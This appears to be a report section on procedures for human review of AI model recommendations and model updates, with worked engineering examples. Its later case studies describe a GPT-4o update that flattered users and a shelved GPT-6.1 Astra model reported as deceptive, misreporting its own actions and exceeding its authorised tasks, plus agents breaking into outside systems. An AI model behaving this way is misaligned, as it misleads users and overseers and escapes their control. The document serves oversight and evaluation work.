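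In a 1990 meta-analysis, Charles Schwenk found that people who received a critique along with an expert's recommendation made better decisions than people who received only the recommendation. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that a sincere dissenter led people to think of more and better solutions to a problem than someone they knew to be playing devil's advocate. In a 2002 experiment by Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, groups of business people tended to look for information that supported the option they already favoured. Real disagreement within the group reduced this bias more than an assigned critic did.

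Listeners can discount an argument when they know the speaker doesn't believe it, and a group that has heard such an argument may feel it has considered the opposing view. A chair should therefore look first for somebody who does disagree. Written judgements help because they show who would have decided differently without anyone first having to say so in public. The chair needs to assign a critic only if everyone agrees.

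Reviewers can also use a model to criticise a recommendation. Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues reported in 2024 that groups relied more appropriately on an AI's recommendations when a language model generated arguments against those recommendations, usually without perceiving much extra workload. Also in 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code written by another model. It found more bugs than contractors paid to review the code, but it also reported some that did not exist. Contractors working with the model found about as many bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

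A model can produce a critique with almost no effort, so most of the effort goes into checking it. The critique also fails where the author and the critic have the same blind spot. Nobody in the meeting has to worry about being judged by the model, so its objections are easy both to raise and to ignore.

### A second reviewer who has not seen the first verdict

Two people review the same recommendation separately, and the software hides each verdict until both have filed one. If they disagree, they compare evidence. If they still can't agree, a third person decides.

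Hiding the verdict matters even for experts. In 2006 Itiel Dror and colleagues gave five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that each had declared a match in casework years earlier. The researchers told them that the pair came from a notorious case in which the FBI had wrongly declared a match. Only one examiner declared a match again. Forensic scientists have since developed a procedure called linear sequential unmasking, in which examiners document what they see in the evidence before they receive information that might sway them. *A Forensic Science-Based Model* (2025) adapts an expanded version of the procedure to mental health assessments, and argues that experts can't remove their biases just by being aware of them.

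Survey researchers use the term "dependent verification" for checks in which the checker sees the first person's answer. Beck and colleagues built their emissions experiment on that research. They also cite evidence that people who correct a machine's labels make more systematic errors than people who label from scratch, and that agreement between several such people can make their work look better than it is. Two reviewers may agree only because both started from the model's answer.

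In the worked example, suppose two reviewers each have the assumed 70% catch rate and 5% false challenge rate, and make mistakes independently.

| 1,000 recommendations, assumed numbers | Wrong | Correct | Share that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both reviewers object | 19.6 | 2.4 | 89% |
| One reviewer objects | 16.8 | 91.2 | 16% |
| Neither objects | 3.6 | 866.4 | 0.4% |

A single reviewer's objection was justified 37% of the time. When two people object independently, they are almost certainly right, and a programme leader can act on their objection without much further inquiry. The second review stops 8.4 of the errors that the first reviewer missed, but only half as many if the second reviewer sees the first verdict and simply accepts it half the time (another assumption).

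The second review takes another 333 hours a month, and people then have to settle 108 disagreements, most of them about correct recommendations. The two reviews also aren't independent if both reviewers work from the same incomplete file. For example, two engineers who receive a wiring plan that omits the indoor unit will probably both miss it.

### Checklists and defined roles

In the code inspections at IBM that Fagan described in a 1976 paper, each person had a job. A moderator who had not written the code organised the inspection. The designer, the programmer and a tester each prepared alone, then met for no more than about two hours. One of them paraphrased the code aloud while the others looked for errors, using a list of common error types. They recorded errors without trying to fix them, because discussing solutions would use up the meeting time. The author then corrected the code,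 and the moderator confirmed the corrections. In Fagan's comparison, inspected code had 38% fewer errors in later testing than code checked by a team in an informal walk-through.

Adam Porter, Lawrence Votta and Victor Basili tested which parts of such inspections help. In an experiment published in 1995, 48 graduate students looked for faults in software requirements. Students with a general checklist found no more faults than students with no method. Students who each had a procedure for finding one particular class of fault did about 35% better. The meetings produced no net gain, because teams found about as many new faults there as they lost from members' individual lists. Fagan's division of labour may therefore have helped reviewers more than his checklist or his meeting did.

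Evidence from medicine is also mixed. In a 2009 study, deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% when eight hospitals adopted the World Health Organization's surgical checklist, but a 2014 study of 101 hospitals in Ontario found no significant fall. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a mnemonic checklist that improved medical students' diagnoses in written cases. It also describes a trial in which training students in forcing steps did not reduce their errors.

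A checklist works best when each line requires the reviewer to record a fact. "Rating on the unit's label, in amperes" is harder to fill in without looking at the label than "calculations checked". Splitting the lines among reviewers follows Porter and colleagues' result. In the heat pump example, one reviewer could compare wires with ratings while another looked only for loads and conditions that the tool was never given.

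Software teams now give much of their review checklist to automated reviewers. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 55% of respondents to the questions on AI review had added their team's expectations to reusable instructions for the automated reviewer, or had seen others do so, and 47% had told it which concerns to look for. This suits items that a machine can settle, but a checklist reflects past mistakes, so it won't include new kinds of error, whether a person or a machine is using it.

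### Making the author show evidence first

In one procedure, the reviewer requires certain evidence from the author before starting and returns incomplete submissions unread. A reasonable minimum is a statement of what the change should achieve, a test that failed before the change and passes after it, the alternatives the author rejected and why, and a list of what nobody has verified.

Teams often lack this evidence. Among Newman and colleagues' respondents, 40% said that at least half the time they saw pull requests without evidence of adequate testing, though the problem had not clearly grown since AI-assisted authoring began. One interviewee has his team submit a written plan explaining the design along with the change. He also asks authors to run an AI review before they submit, then runs the same review himself to check that they did. Another wanted a clear signal that a change was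 ready for human review, because there is little point in reading one that the author will revise ten times in response to automated comments.

Nobody measured whether these practices caught more faults, but a 2019 experiment by Davide Spadini and colleagues suggests that evidence affects what reviewers notice. Reviewers who read the tests before the code found more faults in the tests and about as many in the code, but noticed fewer problems that would make the code hard to maintain.

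The way a model presents its output can also affect whether people follow it. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to someone in a mental health crisis. A biased model's recommendations made both groups choose the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the same model only flagged a feature of the situation, without recommending an action, their decisions stayed unbiased. A maintenance model could similarly report that vibration has fallen by 30% and leave its recommendation to defer the work off the first screen.

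These procedures are weakest when they rely on evidence written by the model, because a language model can invent three plausible rejected alternatives in seconds. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiment, each faulty plan led to a draft with the same fault, so comparing the two did not reveal the fault. The person who asked for the work should therefore write the statement of intent before the model starts. The reviewer should ask for evidence that is hard to fake, such as the log of the failing test.

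### Protecting the person who objects

During the space shuttle Columbia's final flight, engineers wanted photographs that managers did not pursue. After the accident, the investigation board recommended a technical authority that would own the technical requirements and any waivers to them, with funding independent of the shuttle programme. NASA has since set up technical authorities for engineering, safety, and health and medical matters. A project manager who wants to depart from a requirement needs agreement from someone whose budget and career do not depend on that project's schedule.

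NASA also has a procedure for formal dissent. A person who disagrees with a decision can support it anyway or take the disagreement higher. If they take it higher, both sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and reasons, and their recommendations. The next level of management and the corresponding technical authority hear the case, which can go as far as NASA's Administrator. The dissenter receives the decision and the reasons for it. Managers should normally wait for the outcome, but they may go ahead at their own risk if they tell the level above.

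In June 2006, before the second shuttle flight after Columbia, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety said the shuttle should not fly until engineers had dealt with foam on another part of the tank. The Administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, arguing that the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. Both men recorded their objections and did not appeal. Unlike the managers who received the three-minute summary in 2003, Griffin knew who disagreed and why when he made his decision. The shuttle landed safely, though that doesn't prove he was right.

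Few experiments test a whole arrangement like this, but Solomon Asch's studies of conformity in the 1950s support one part of it. People often agreed with a group's obviously wrong answer about the length of a line, but they did so only about a quarter as often when one other person gave the right answer. A technical authority can be that kind of ally for a junior engineer.

Giving people the right to stop work does not ensure that they will use it. Workers on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig had that right in 2010, and nobody used it before the blowout that killed 11 people. Using it means halting expensive work on a suspicion, so an organisation that wants people to do so has to treat mistaken stops as a normal expense.

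### One recommendation in 45 minutes

In a hypothetical session with assumed numbers, a maintenance model recommends replacing a cooling-water pump in September instead of during the March shutdown, 26 weeks earlier. The delay saves $20,000. If the pump fails before September, a standby pump takes over and the emergency repair costs an extra $30,000. If no standby is available, the plant stops and the failure costs $500,000.

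Four people attend. A reliability engineer runs the model and is accountable for its recommendation. A pump engineer and an operations supervisor review the recommendation, and a maintenance manager makes and signs the decision.

In the first 10 minutes, the reliability engineer hands out the pump's vibration readings, oil tests and repair history, but not the recommendation. The others write their judgements separately. The pump engineer writes that the pump should be replaced in March, estimates a 15% chance of failure by September, and notes that vibration fell in January although nobody repaired anything. The supervisor would defer the replacement and estimates a 5% chance of failure. The manager also writes a judgement and keeps it face down.

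From minute 10 to minute 15, the supervisor and the pump engineer read their notes aloud. The manager says nothing yet, so that nobody changes their view to match the manager's.

From minute 15 to minute 22, the reliability engineer reveals that the model recommends deferral and estimates a 3% chance of failure. She shows that 2 of the 60 similar pumps the model had rated equally safe later failed. She explains why she rejected changing only the bearings, and reads out the model's inputs, which include "standby available".

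From minute 22 to minute 32, the manager asks the pump engineer, who already favors March, to argue for it. The engineer says a technician fitted a new vibration sensor in January, which may be why the readings fell. The manager then asks everyone to imagine that the pump has failed in May and to write down what happens next. The supervisor writes, "Plant stops. The standby is away for overhaul for eight weeks from April." Nobody had entered the overhaul in the model's data.

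In minutes 32 to 38, the reliability engineer works out how the standby's availability affects the decision. If a standby is always available, deferral is cheaper on average unless the chance of failure is above 67% (20,000 / 30,000). If the standby is away for 8 of the 26 weeks, and a failure is equally likely in any week, the average failure costs about $175,000 and the threshold falls to about 11%. Before, the model's 3% and the pump engineer's 15% both favored deferral. Now the model's estimate is below the threshold and the pump engineer's is above it, so the decision depends on which is right. All four then write a second judgement.

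**Minutes 38 to 45.** The manager defers the replacement on condition that the workshop postpones the standby's overhaul until after September and a technician checks the vibration this week with a separate instrument. If the reading is above the alarm limit, the company will replace the pump in March. The manager then asks each person by name whether they agree, disagree but will support the decision, or want to escalate it. The pump engineer will support it but records a dissent: "The standby is overdue for overhaul and may not start. Test it monthly, and replace the main pump at once if it fails to start." The manager adds the monthly test and signs. The reliability engineer notes that the model should be given the standby's schedule.

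In this example the supervisor, who had agreed with the model, raised the useful objection because somebody asked a question about consequences that couldn't be answered from the pump's records.

### What survives high volume

The session takes three person-hours, plus perhaps two to prepare. In the high-volume version of the assumed company, reviewers had 500 hours a month in total.

| Procedure (assumed times) | Time per recommendation | 1,000 a month | 3,100 a month |
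|---|---|---|---|
| Recording a judgement first | 2 minutes | 33 hours | 103 hours |
| Independent second review | 20 minutes | 333 hours | 1,033 hours |
| 45-minute session with preparation | 5 hours | 5,000 hours | 15,500 hours |

Suppose a session takes 5 hours of work and raises the catch rate from 70% to an assumed 90%. If 4% of recommendations are wrong, the session saves time only when an undetected error would lose more than 625 hours of work (5 / (0.04 × 0.2)). The loss from a plant shutdown easily exceeds that, but the loss from a faulty pull request hardly ever does. A second independent review takes less time, so it can cover a larger group, such as the changes that triage marks as risky. Human critics and inspection meetings are better suited to decisions where an error would lose the most work.

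Reviewers can record a judgement first even at high volume, but the evidence for this procedure is too weak to require it for every recommendation. A company could try it on short, checkable answers and plant errors to see whether reviewers catch enough additional ones to justify the false challenges. Automated reviewers can check the factual items on a checklist and write a first critique of any number of recommendations, provided that someone tracks how many of their objections are mistaken. The right to record a dissent or stop a change can apply to every recommendation, since it takes almost no time until somebody uses it.

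Requiring evidence from the author is the procedure best suited to reviewing many recommendations. The people and models producing the recommendations do most of the work it requires, so as they produce more, the requirement adds work mainly for them rather than for the reviewers.

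## How to show reviewers what changed in a model

A reviewer who has worked with a model for a year knows a lot about it that nobody has written down. She may recalculate every load on a heat pump with two outdoor units, because the model got several of those wrong last winter, but approve its kitchen circuits after a quick look. A model change can suddenly make this knowledge wrong. Model changes include any change to the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), training data, prompt, tools or thresholds that can alter its recommendations, so editing one sentence in a prompt counts.

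### Why a better model can lead to worse decisions

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose model predicts with 95% accuracy whether discharged patients will return to hospital. After a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients, and the doctor has no way of knowing this.

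In a game that tested the idea, online workers sorted box-like objects into defective and not defective, with help from a simulated AI called Marvin. The game assigned the right answers at random, so workers couldn't get better at the task itself and could only learn which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares. Accepting a right answer from Marvin earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one lost 16. Workers who didn't trust Marvin could have the game compute the right answer, which earned nothing.

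Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85% halfway through the 150 rounds. For some workers, it kept failing on the same kind of object, but less often. For others, it failed on only part of the original group, such as small blue squares. For a third set of workers, it began failing on objects it used to get right, and they earned less than they would have with no update. The other updates raised earnings.

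The payoffs can make the loss large. Before the update, a worker who knew exactly where Marvin failed would earn 3.2 cents a round on average. Suppose the update moved every error to objects on which this worker trusted Marvin. In 100 rounds, the worker would needlessly compute 20 answers that Marvin now had right, accept 65 right answers and accept 15 wrong ones. Earnings would fall to 0.2 cents a round, even though Marvin made fewer errors than before.

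The workers in the game recovered because they found out after every round whether they had been right. Engineers may not learn that a wire is undersized for years, so their old habits could last much longer. But engineers also know about wiring, while the workers had only Marvin's reputation to judge by. An update should therefore do more harm the more reviewers rely on knowing the model instead of checking each recommendation against the evidence.

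### Compatibility and new errors

A new error is a case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. Bansal and colleagues define an update's compatibility score as the share of the old version's right answers that the new version also gets right:

*C* = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version got right)

The rate of new errors is then 1 − *C*. An update with no new errors scores 100% and is safe for every user, whatever they have learned to trust. The paper also defines a looser standard for a single user, which excludes new errors only where that person trusts the model.

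Ordinary training doesn't ensure compatible updates. Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers on 200 past cases, then on 5,000, to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and loan defaults. The classifiers trained on more data always ranked cases by risk better, but compatibility, the share of the old model's correct calls that the new model also got right, ranged from 40% to 76%. Few real updates involve 25 times as much data, and a better ranking doesn't guarantee fewer wrong calls, so these scores probably exaggerate the problem.

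A developer can reduce the number of cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong by adding a penalty for them during training. In the experiments, a mild penalty improved compatibility with little loss of performance, while a heavy one made the new version noticeably worse. Developers can also tailor the penalty to one person's history with the model. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (Martinez, Gal and colleagues, 2020) reports that this improved the trade-off between compatibility and performance by around 20% on average, and by up to 300% for certain users. Companies that rent a model from a supplier can't change its training, but they can measure compatibility.

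The score is easy to misread. Bansal and colleagues write that it falls to 0 if all of the new version's errors are new, but by their formula it reaches 0 only if the new version gets wrong everything the old one got right. When a model is right most of the time, even a troublesome update can score above 95%.

### The worked example after an update

Suppose the example company's supplier offers a new version of the model that makes 30 errors in 1,000 recommendations instead of 40. It fixes 28 of the old errors but makes 18 new ones.

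| 1,000 recommendations, assumed numbers | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 942 | 18 | 960 |
| Old version wrong | 28 | 12 | 40 |
| Total | 970 | 30 | 1,000 |

The new model is also right on 942 of the 960 decisions that the old model got right, a compatibility of 98.1%. The other 18 (1.9%) are new errors, which are unfamiliar to reviewers and make up 60% of the new model's errors.

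If reviewers catch 70% of the 12 familiar errors and an assumed 20% of the 18 new ones, they miss 3.6 familiar errors and 14.4 new ones, or 18 in total, compared with 12 before the update. To miss no more errors than before, they would have to catch at least 53% of the new ones.

Reviewers who are used to the old version's errors can also make false challenges. In the worst case, they keep objecting to 70% of the cases that the new version has fixed. They would then make about 67 false challenges instead of 48, and the share of their challenges that are justified would fall from 37% to 15%.

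Even the improvement is uncertain. McNemar's test compares two versions on the same cases, using only the cases that one got right and the other got wrong. With *b* fixed errors and *c* new ones, the statistic is

(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

which here is 10² / 46, or about 2.2. Two equally good versions would produce a split at least this uneven about 14% of the time (*p* ≈ 0.14). The 95% interval runs from about 3 more errors per 1,000 to 23 fewer. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of this size, the company would need about 3,600 cases. It doesn't need a larger sample to know that the new errors exist, because it has 18 of them in hand.

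### Preparing the review session

The company could review the update in a meeting of about two hours, with most of the work done beforehand. The person responsible for the model presents the update. At least two engineers who review the model's recommendations every day examine the update, and a manager decides. They write down their own views before hearing each other's.

At the start of the session, before anyone sees results, the model's owner writes down what changed, which problem the change should solve and which measure should improve. If the aim was better load calculations for two-unit heat pumps, a change in the model's wiring recommendations for garden lights is a side effect that someone has to explain. An average score combines the intended gain with the side effects.

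The company can next show reviewers the cases where the two versions disagree. It doesn't need to find the right answer for all 1,000 recommendations to compare the versions, because cases where both give the same answer can't favour either. In the assumed example, experts would have to settle the 46 cases where exactly one version is right, plus any where both are wrong in different ways. At an hour each, that is roughly a week's work for one person. This review will miss most of the 12 errors that both versions make, and experts can find those only by separately checking cases where the versions agree.

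Language models can answer the same question differently on different days, so the owner should run the old version twice. If its answers differ between runs in 30 of 1,000 cases, much of the difference between versions may be chance. Two drafts of a program will never match word for word, so the comparison should cover their results, such as wire sizes, the files a change touches and the tests it passes.

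The meeting has time for perhaps 20 disagreements. The owner should choose ten at random, to show what the update typically does. In the example, about six of those would be fixes and four would be new errors. The other ten should be the disagreements where a wrong answer from the new version would do the most damage, such as every case where it chose a thinner wire. The owner should report the two groups separately, because the second ten can't be used to estimate how often the new version fails.

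### Tools that describe the differences

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes an automated way to find differences between two language models. Both models answer the same 1,000 prompts from real conversations with chatbots. For each prompt, another language model lists the differences between the two answers. Software groups similar differences, and a language model then summarises each group in one statement and notes which of the two models the statement describes. The paper reports that this method does about as well as a more elaborate one, which looks for differences in the internal activity of a third model as it reads the answers.

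In *BehaviorBox*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) look for kinds of text that one model is more likely to produce than another. Their examples include "were" in phrases like "if you were" and exclamation marks after emotional statements. *VERBA* (2025) also uses language models to describe differences between models.

These tools could help reviewers notice a change that nobody thought to test for. Their output is only a list of suggestions, because a difference isn't necessarily an error. A method that looks for recurring patterns will also tend to miss a fault that appears in one case out of 1,000, which may be the most important one. An engineering company would have to run the tools on its own past cases, since chatbot conversations contain few wiring plans.

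### Results by type of case and old disputes

Average accuracy can rise while one kind of work gets much worse. Suppose the assumed company's recommendations are wiring plans of three types.

| Type of plan (assumed numbers) | Plans | Old version's errors | Fixed | New errors | New version's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor circuits | 600 | 12 | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| Heat pumps with two outdoor units | 250 | 22 | 16 | 2 | 8 |
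| Other outdoor circuits | 150 | 6 | 3 | 15 | 18 |
| All | 1,000 | 40 | 28 | 18 | 30 |

Reviewers who learned to worry about two-unit heat pumps are now checking the wrong circuits. The new version's error rate on other outdoor circuits has tripled to 12%, perhaps because it no longer mentions wire rated for wet locations. McNemar's statistic for that row is 8 (*p* about 0.005), so the evidence for this loss is stronger than the evidence for the overall gain. If the company splits the results into enough types, one will look bad by chance, so it should choose the types before looking at the results.

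Based on the table, the company could also use the new version for the first two types and keep the old one for other outdoor circuits, instead of accepting or rejecting the whole update. That would leave 18 errors in 1,000 recommendations, only 3 of them new, and at the assumed catch rates reviewers would miss about 7. The company would have to run both versions and confirm the result on fresh cases, because choosing the better version for each type on the same data makes the combination look more accurate than it is.

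The owner then runs the new version on old cases where reviewers stopped the recommendation. This shows reviewers which of their old objections they can drop. It is a poor test of the update as a whole, because people dispute the old version's errors far more often than its successes. In the assumed month, replaying the 76 challenges would show about 20 fixes and one new error, while the update's true totals are 28 fixes and 18 new errors. The replay would make the update look even better if the supplier had trained the new version on the disputes.

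### Blind comparison and the shadow run

In a blind comparison, a reviewer sees two recommendations for the same case in random order, without being told which version of the model made each one. The reviewer says which one they would sign and writes down what is wrong with the other. Hiding the version keeps reviewers from favouring a recommendation because its version is new or familiar. The written reasons may reveal a problem that no test measures, such as a plan that is correct but so terse that an electrician could misread it.

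Reviewers who see two different answers side by side can guess that something is probably wrong, so this exercise can't show how many new errors they would catch on an ordinary day. To measure that, the company can plant the 18 new errors one at a time in reviewers' normal work. If reviewers caught 4 of the 18, the 95% interval for their catch rate would run from about 9% to 45%, entirely below the 53% they need. The manager could then conclude, even from this small test, that reviewers aren't ready for the update.

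In a shadow run, the new version works on live cases, but only the old version's recommendations reach reviewers and take effect. This can reveal problems that a tidy archive doesn't contain, such as blurred photographs of labels, missing fields or products that came out last week. In two weeks the assumed company would collect about 23 cases where exactly one version is right. Reviewers shouldn't see the shadow recommendations while they judge the real ones.

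A shadow run can't show how reviewers will react to the new version. Shadow runs are also difficult with coding agents, because what an agent does next depends on the result of its last action. The agent therefore needs an isolated copy of the system to act on, and the copy will differ from the real one in some ways.

### A limited release and a written decision

If the update passes, the company can first use it for a small share of the work. A first month without reported problems is weak evidence that the update works well. With 100 recommendations a month and the assumed numbers, reviewers would miss about 1.8 errors a month on average, and in about one month in six they would miss none. Most missed errors would also surface too late to help the company judge the update.

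The company should therefore base any decision to return to the old version on signs that appear quickly. It might switch back if reviewers catch fewer than half of the planted outdoor errors, if the two versions disagree more often than they did in the shadow run, or if even one plan with a dangerous wire passes review. It should decide in advance who can order the switch without calling a meeting, and check that the supplier will keep the old version available. It also needs a list of every recommendation the new version made, because any wire installed because of them will still be in the walls.

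The manager signs a written decision that lists the work the new version may do, the conditions for reversing the decision and any dissent. It should also say where the new version is worse. Reviewers need at most half a page from it, which in the example could read: "Check every outdoor circuit for wire rated for wet locations. Load calculations for two-unit heat pumps have improved, so look at the evidence before you object." Programme leaders who see only a summary should get the average figure and the figure for the type of case the new version handles worst.

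### OpenAI's GPT-4o update in April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The new version flattered users. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that it even supported delusions and destructive ideas. If an engineer asks such a model whether 12-gauge wire will do, it may call the wire an excellent choice even when it isn't.

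OpenAI published two accounts of the update that made GPT‑4o more sycophantic. The shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to giving too much weight to users' short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains more. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including one that rewarded the model for answers users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. This is a reason to test the combined changes even when each one has passed its own tests.

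Before the launch, OpenAI ran its standard test sets and safety checks and had experienced staff talk to the model. It also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version and the company compares their reactions. The model did well on the test sets, and the users seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the release process had no test for flattery, and OpenAI launched the model.

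The roll-out began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. According to the first account, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

The A/B test failed because it measured whether users liked the answers, and the fault was that the answers were too focused on pleasing users. The update could therefore score better as the fault got worse. An engineering company could make the same mistake by asking reviewers which version they prefer, or by counting how often they approve each version's recommendations, because a more persuasive model would score higher on both.

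OpenAI now says its decision was wrong and that it will block launches over behaviour problems such as deception, even when the only evidence is qualitative. Neither account includes how often testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out fine. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year, and without that false challenge rate nobody can tell how much weight the testers' unease deserved. But even a vague worry could have been a reason to delay the release for a few days, rather than block it, while someone looked for what felt off and built a test for it.

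### Waymo's approval guidelines

Waymo runs driverless taxis, so a bad update can kill someone. Waymo says in *Safe to Deploy* (2025) that it applies the same analysis to safety-relevant software updates as it did to the first launch. In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues at Waymo list twelve criteria for approving a release.

Several of them separate results that an average would combine. Waymo predicts collisions per million miles at each level of severity and compares the rates with those of human drivers and of its own earlier releases. It bases the predictions on real and simulated collisions and near misses from testing and past operations. Another test puts the software in conflicts that other road users cause and compares its results with a benchmark, such as a model of a sober, attentive driver. Each group of scenarios has its own minimum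 score, so good results with cars can't make up for bad ones with cyclists. A further criterion covers rare situations that are likely to injure someone.

At Waymo, the people who own each method write a report on the software release. A committee of senior leaders turns the reports into a recommendation, and a safety board decides. The board approves the targets before the evaluation begins, so no one can choose a target because the release happens to meet it. It also sets the release plan, which includes a gradual roll-out, a cap on the fleet's total mileage and each city's share of those miles. New criteria are usually only informational until Waymo trusts them enough to use them in the formal decision.

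No criterion outranks the others, and the final judgement on the remaining risk is qualitative. Favarò and colleagues say that a single event has blocked a whole deployment and that another has restricted one already under way, but they don't describe either. They also leave out the numerical targets, so outsiders can't tell how strict the process is. All the reviewers they describe work for Waymo. An engineering company that copied the process would need to add a check on whether an update invalidates what reviewers have learned about the model. Waymo's criteria don't include one because nobody approves its cars' individual manoeuvres.

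### The release that OpenAI shelved

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to its flagship model, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and Codex in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous version. In some tests the model didn't accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, it did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which the original Wall Street Journal report did not name.

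ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the new version had improved on "model laziness". Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and pursuing a task "even when it hits friction". An agent that pushes past obstacles will finish more tasks, but it will probably also push past more obstacles that someone put there on purpose. A score for completed tasks would include the extra tasks finished but not the safeguards ignored.

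Inaccurate reports are an especially harmful kind of new error. If a coding agent says it ran the tests when it didn't, reviewers who rely on its description become worse at catching its other errors, including those they already knew to look for.

The published evidence is thin, since the press accounts rest on OpenAI's statements and the Wall Street Journal's reporting and give no scores. OpenAI also had other reasons for caution because its agents had broken into outside systems during the summer, so the same results might not have stopped a release at another time. The decision fits OpenAI's May 2025 promise to treat deception as grounds for blocking a launch. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says OpenAI will use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 after investigating the cause.

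### Agreeing on changes in advance

A company that updates its model every few weeks can't hold a full session each time. Medical regulators have faced the same problem with devices that contain AI. Current guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves such devices, lets a manufacturer submit a plan for future updates along with the device (*Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, 2025). The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make and the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and assesses their impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer doesn't need a new marketing application for each update it covers (Ballard Spahr, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

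An engineering company could write its own similar plan. Retraining on newer wiring plans might go ahead on test results alone, as long as the error rate doesn't double for any type of wiring plan. A model from a different supplier, a new tool or a new kind of recommendation would always need a full session. In the worked example, which uses assumed numbers, the update would not qualify for routine approval because errors on other outdoor circuits tripled.

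Such a plan works only if people recognise which updates are routine. OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to be "fairly subtle" and didn't announce it in advance. A plan that sorted updates by what their developers intended would probably have treated it as routine. Sorting them by how much the output changes is safer. For example, any update that alters more than 2% of recommendations could go to a full session. The same measure helps detect changes that nobody reports. A company that rents its model can run a fixed set of old cases every week, and if the answers suddenly shift more than usual, it should ask the supplier what changed.
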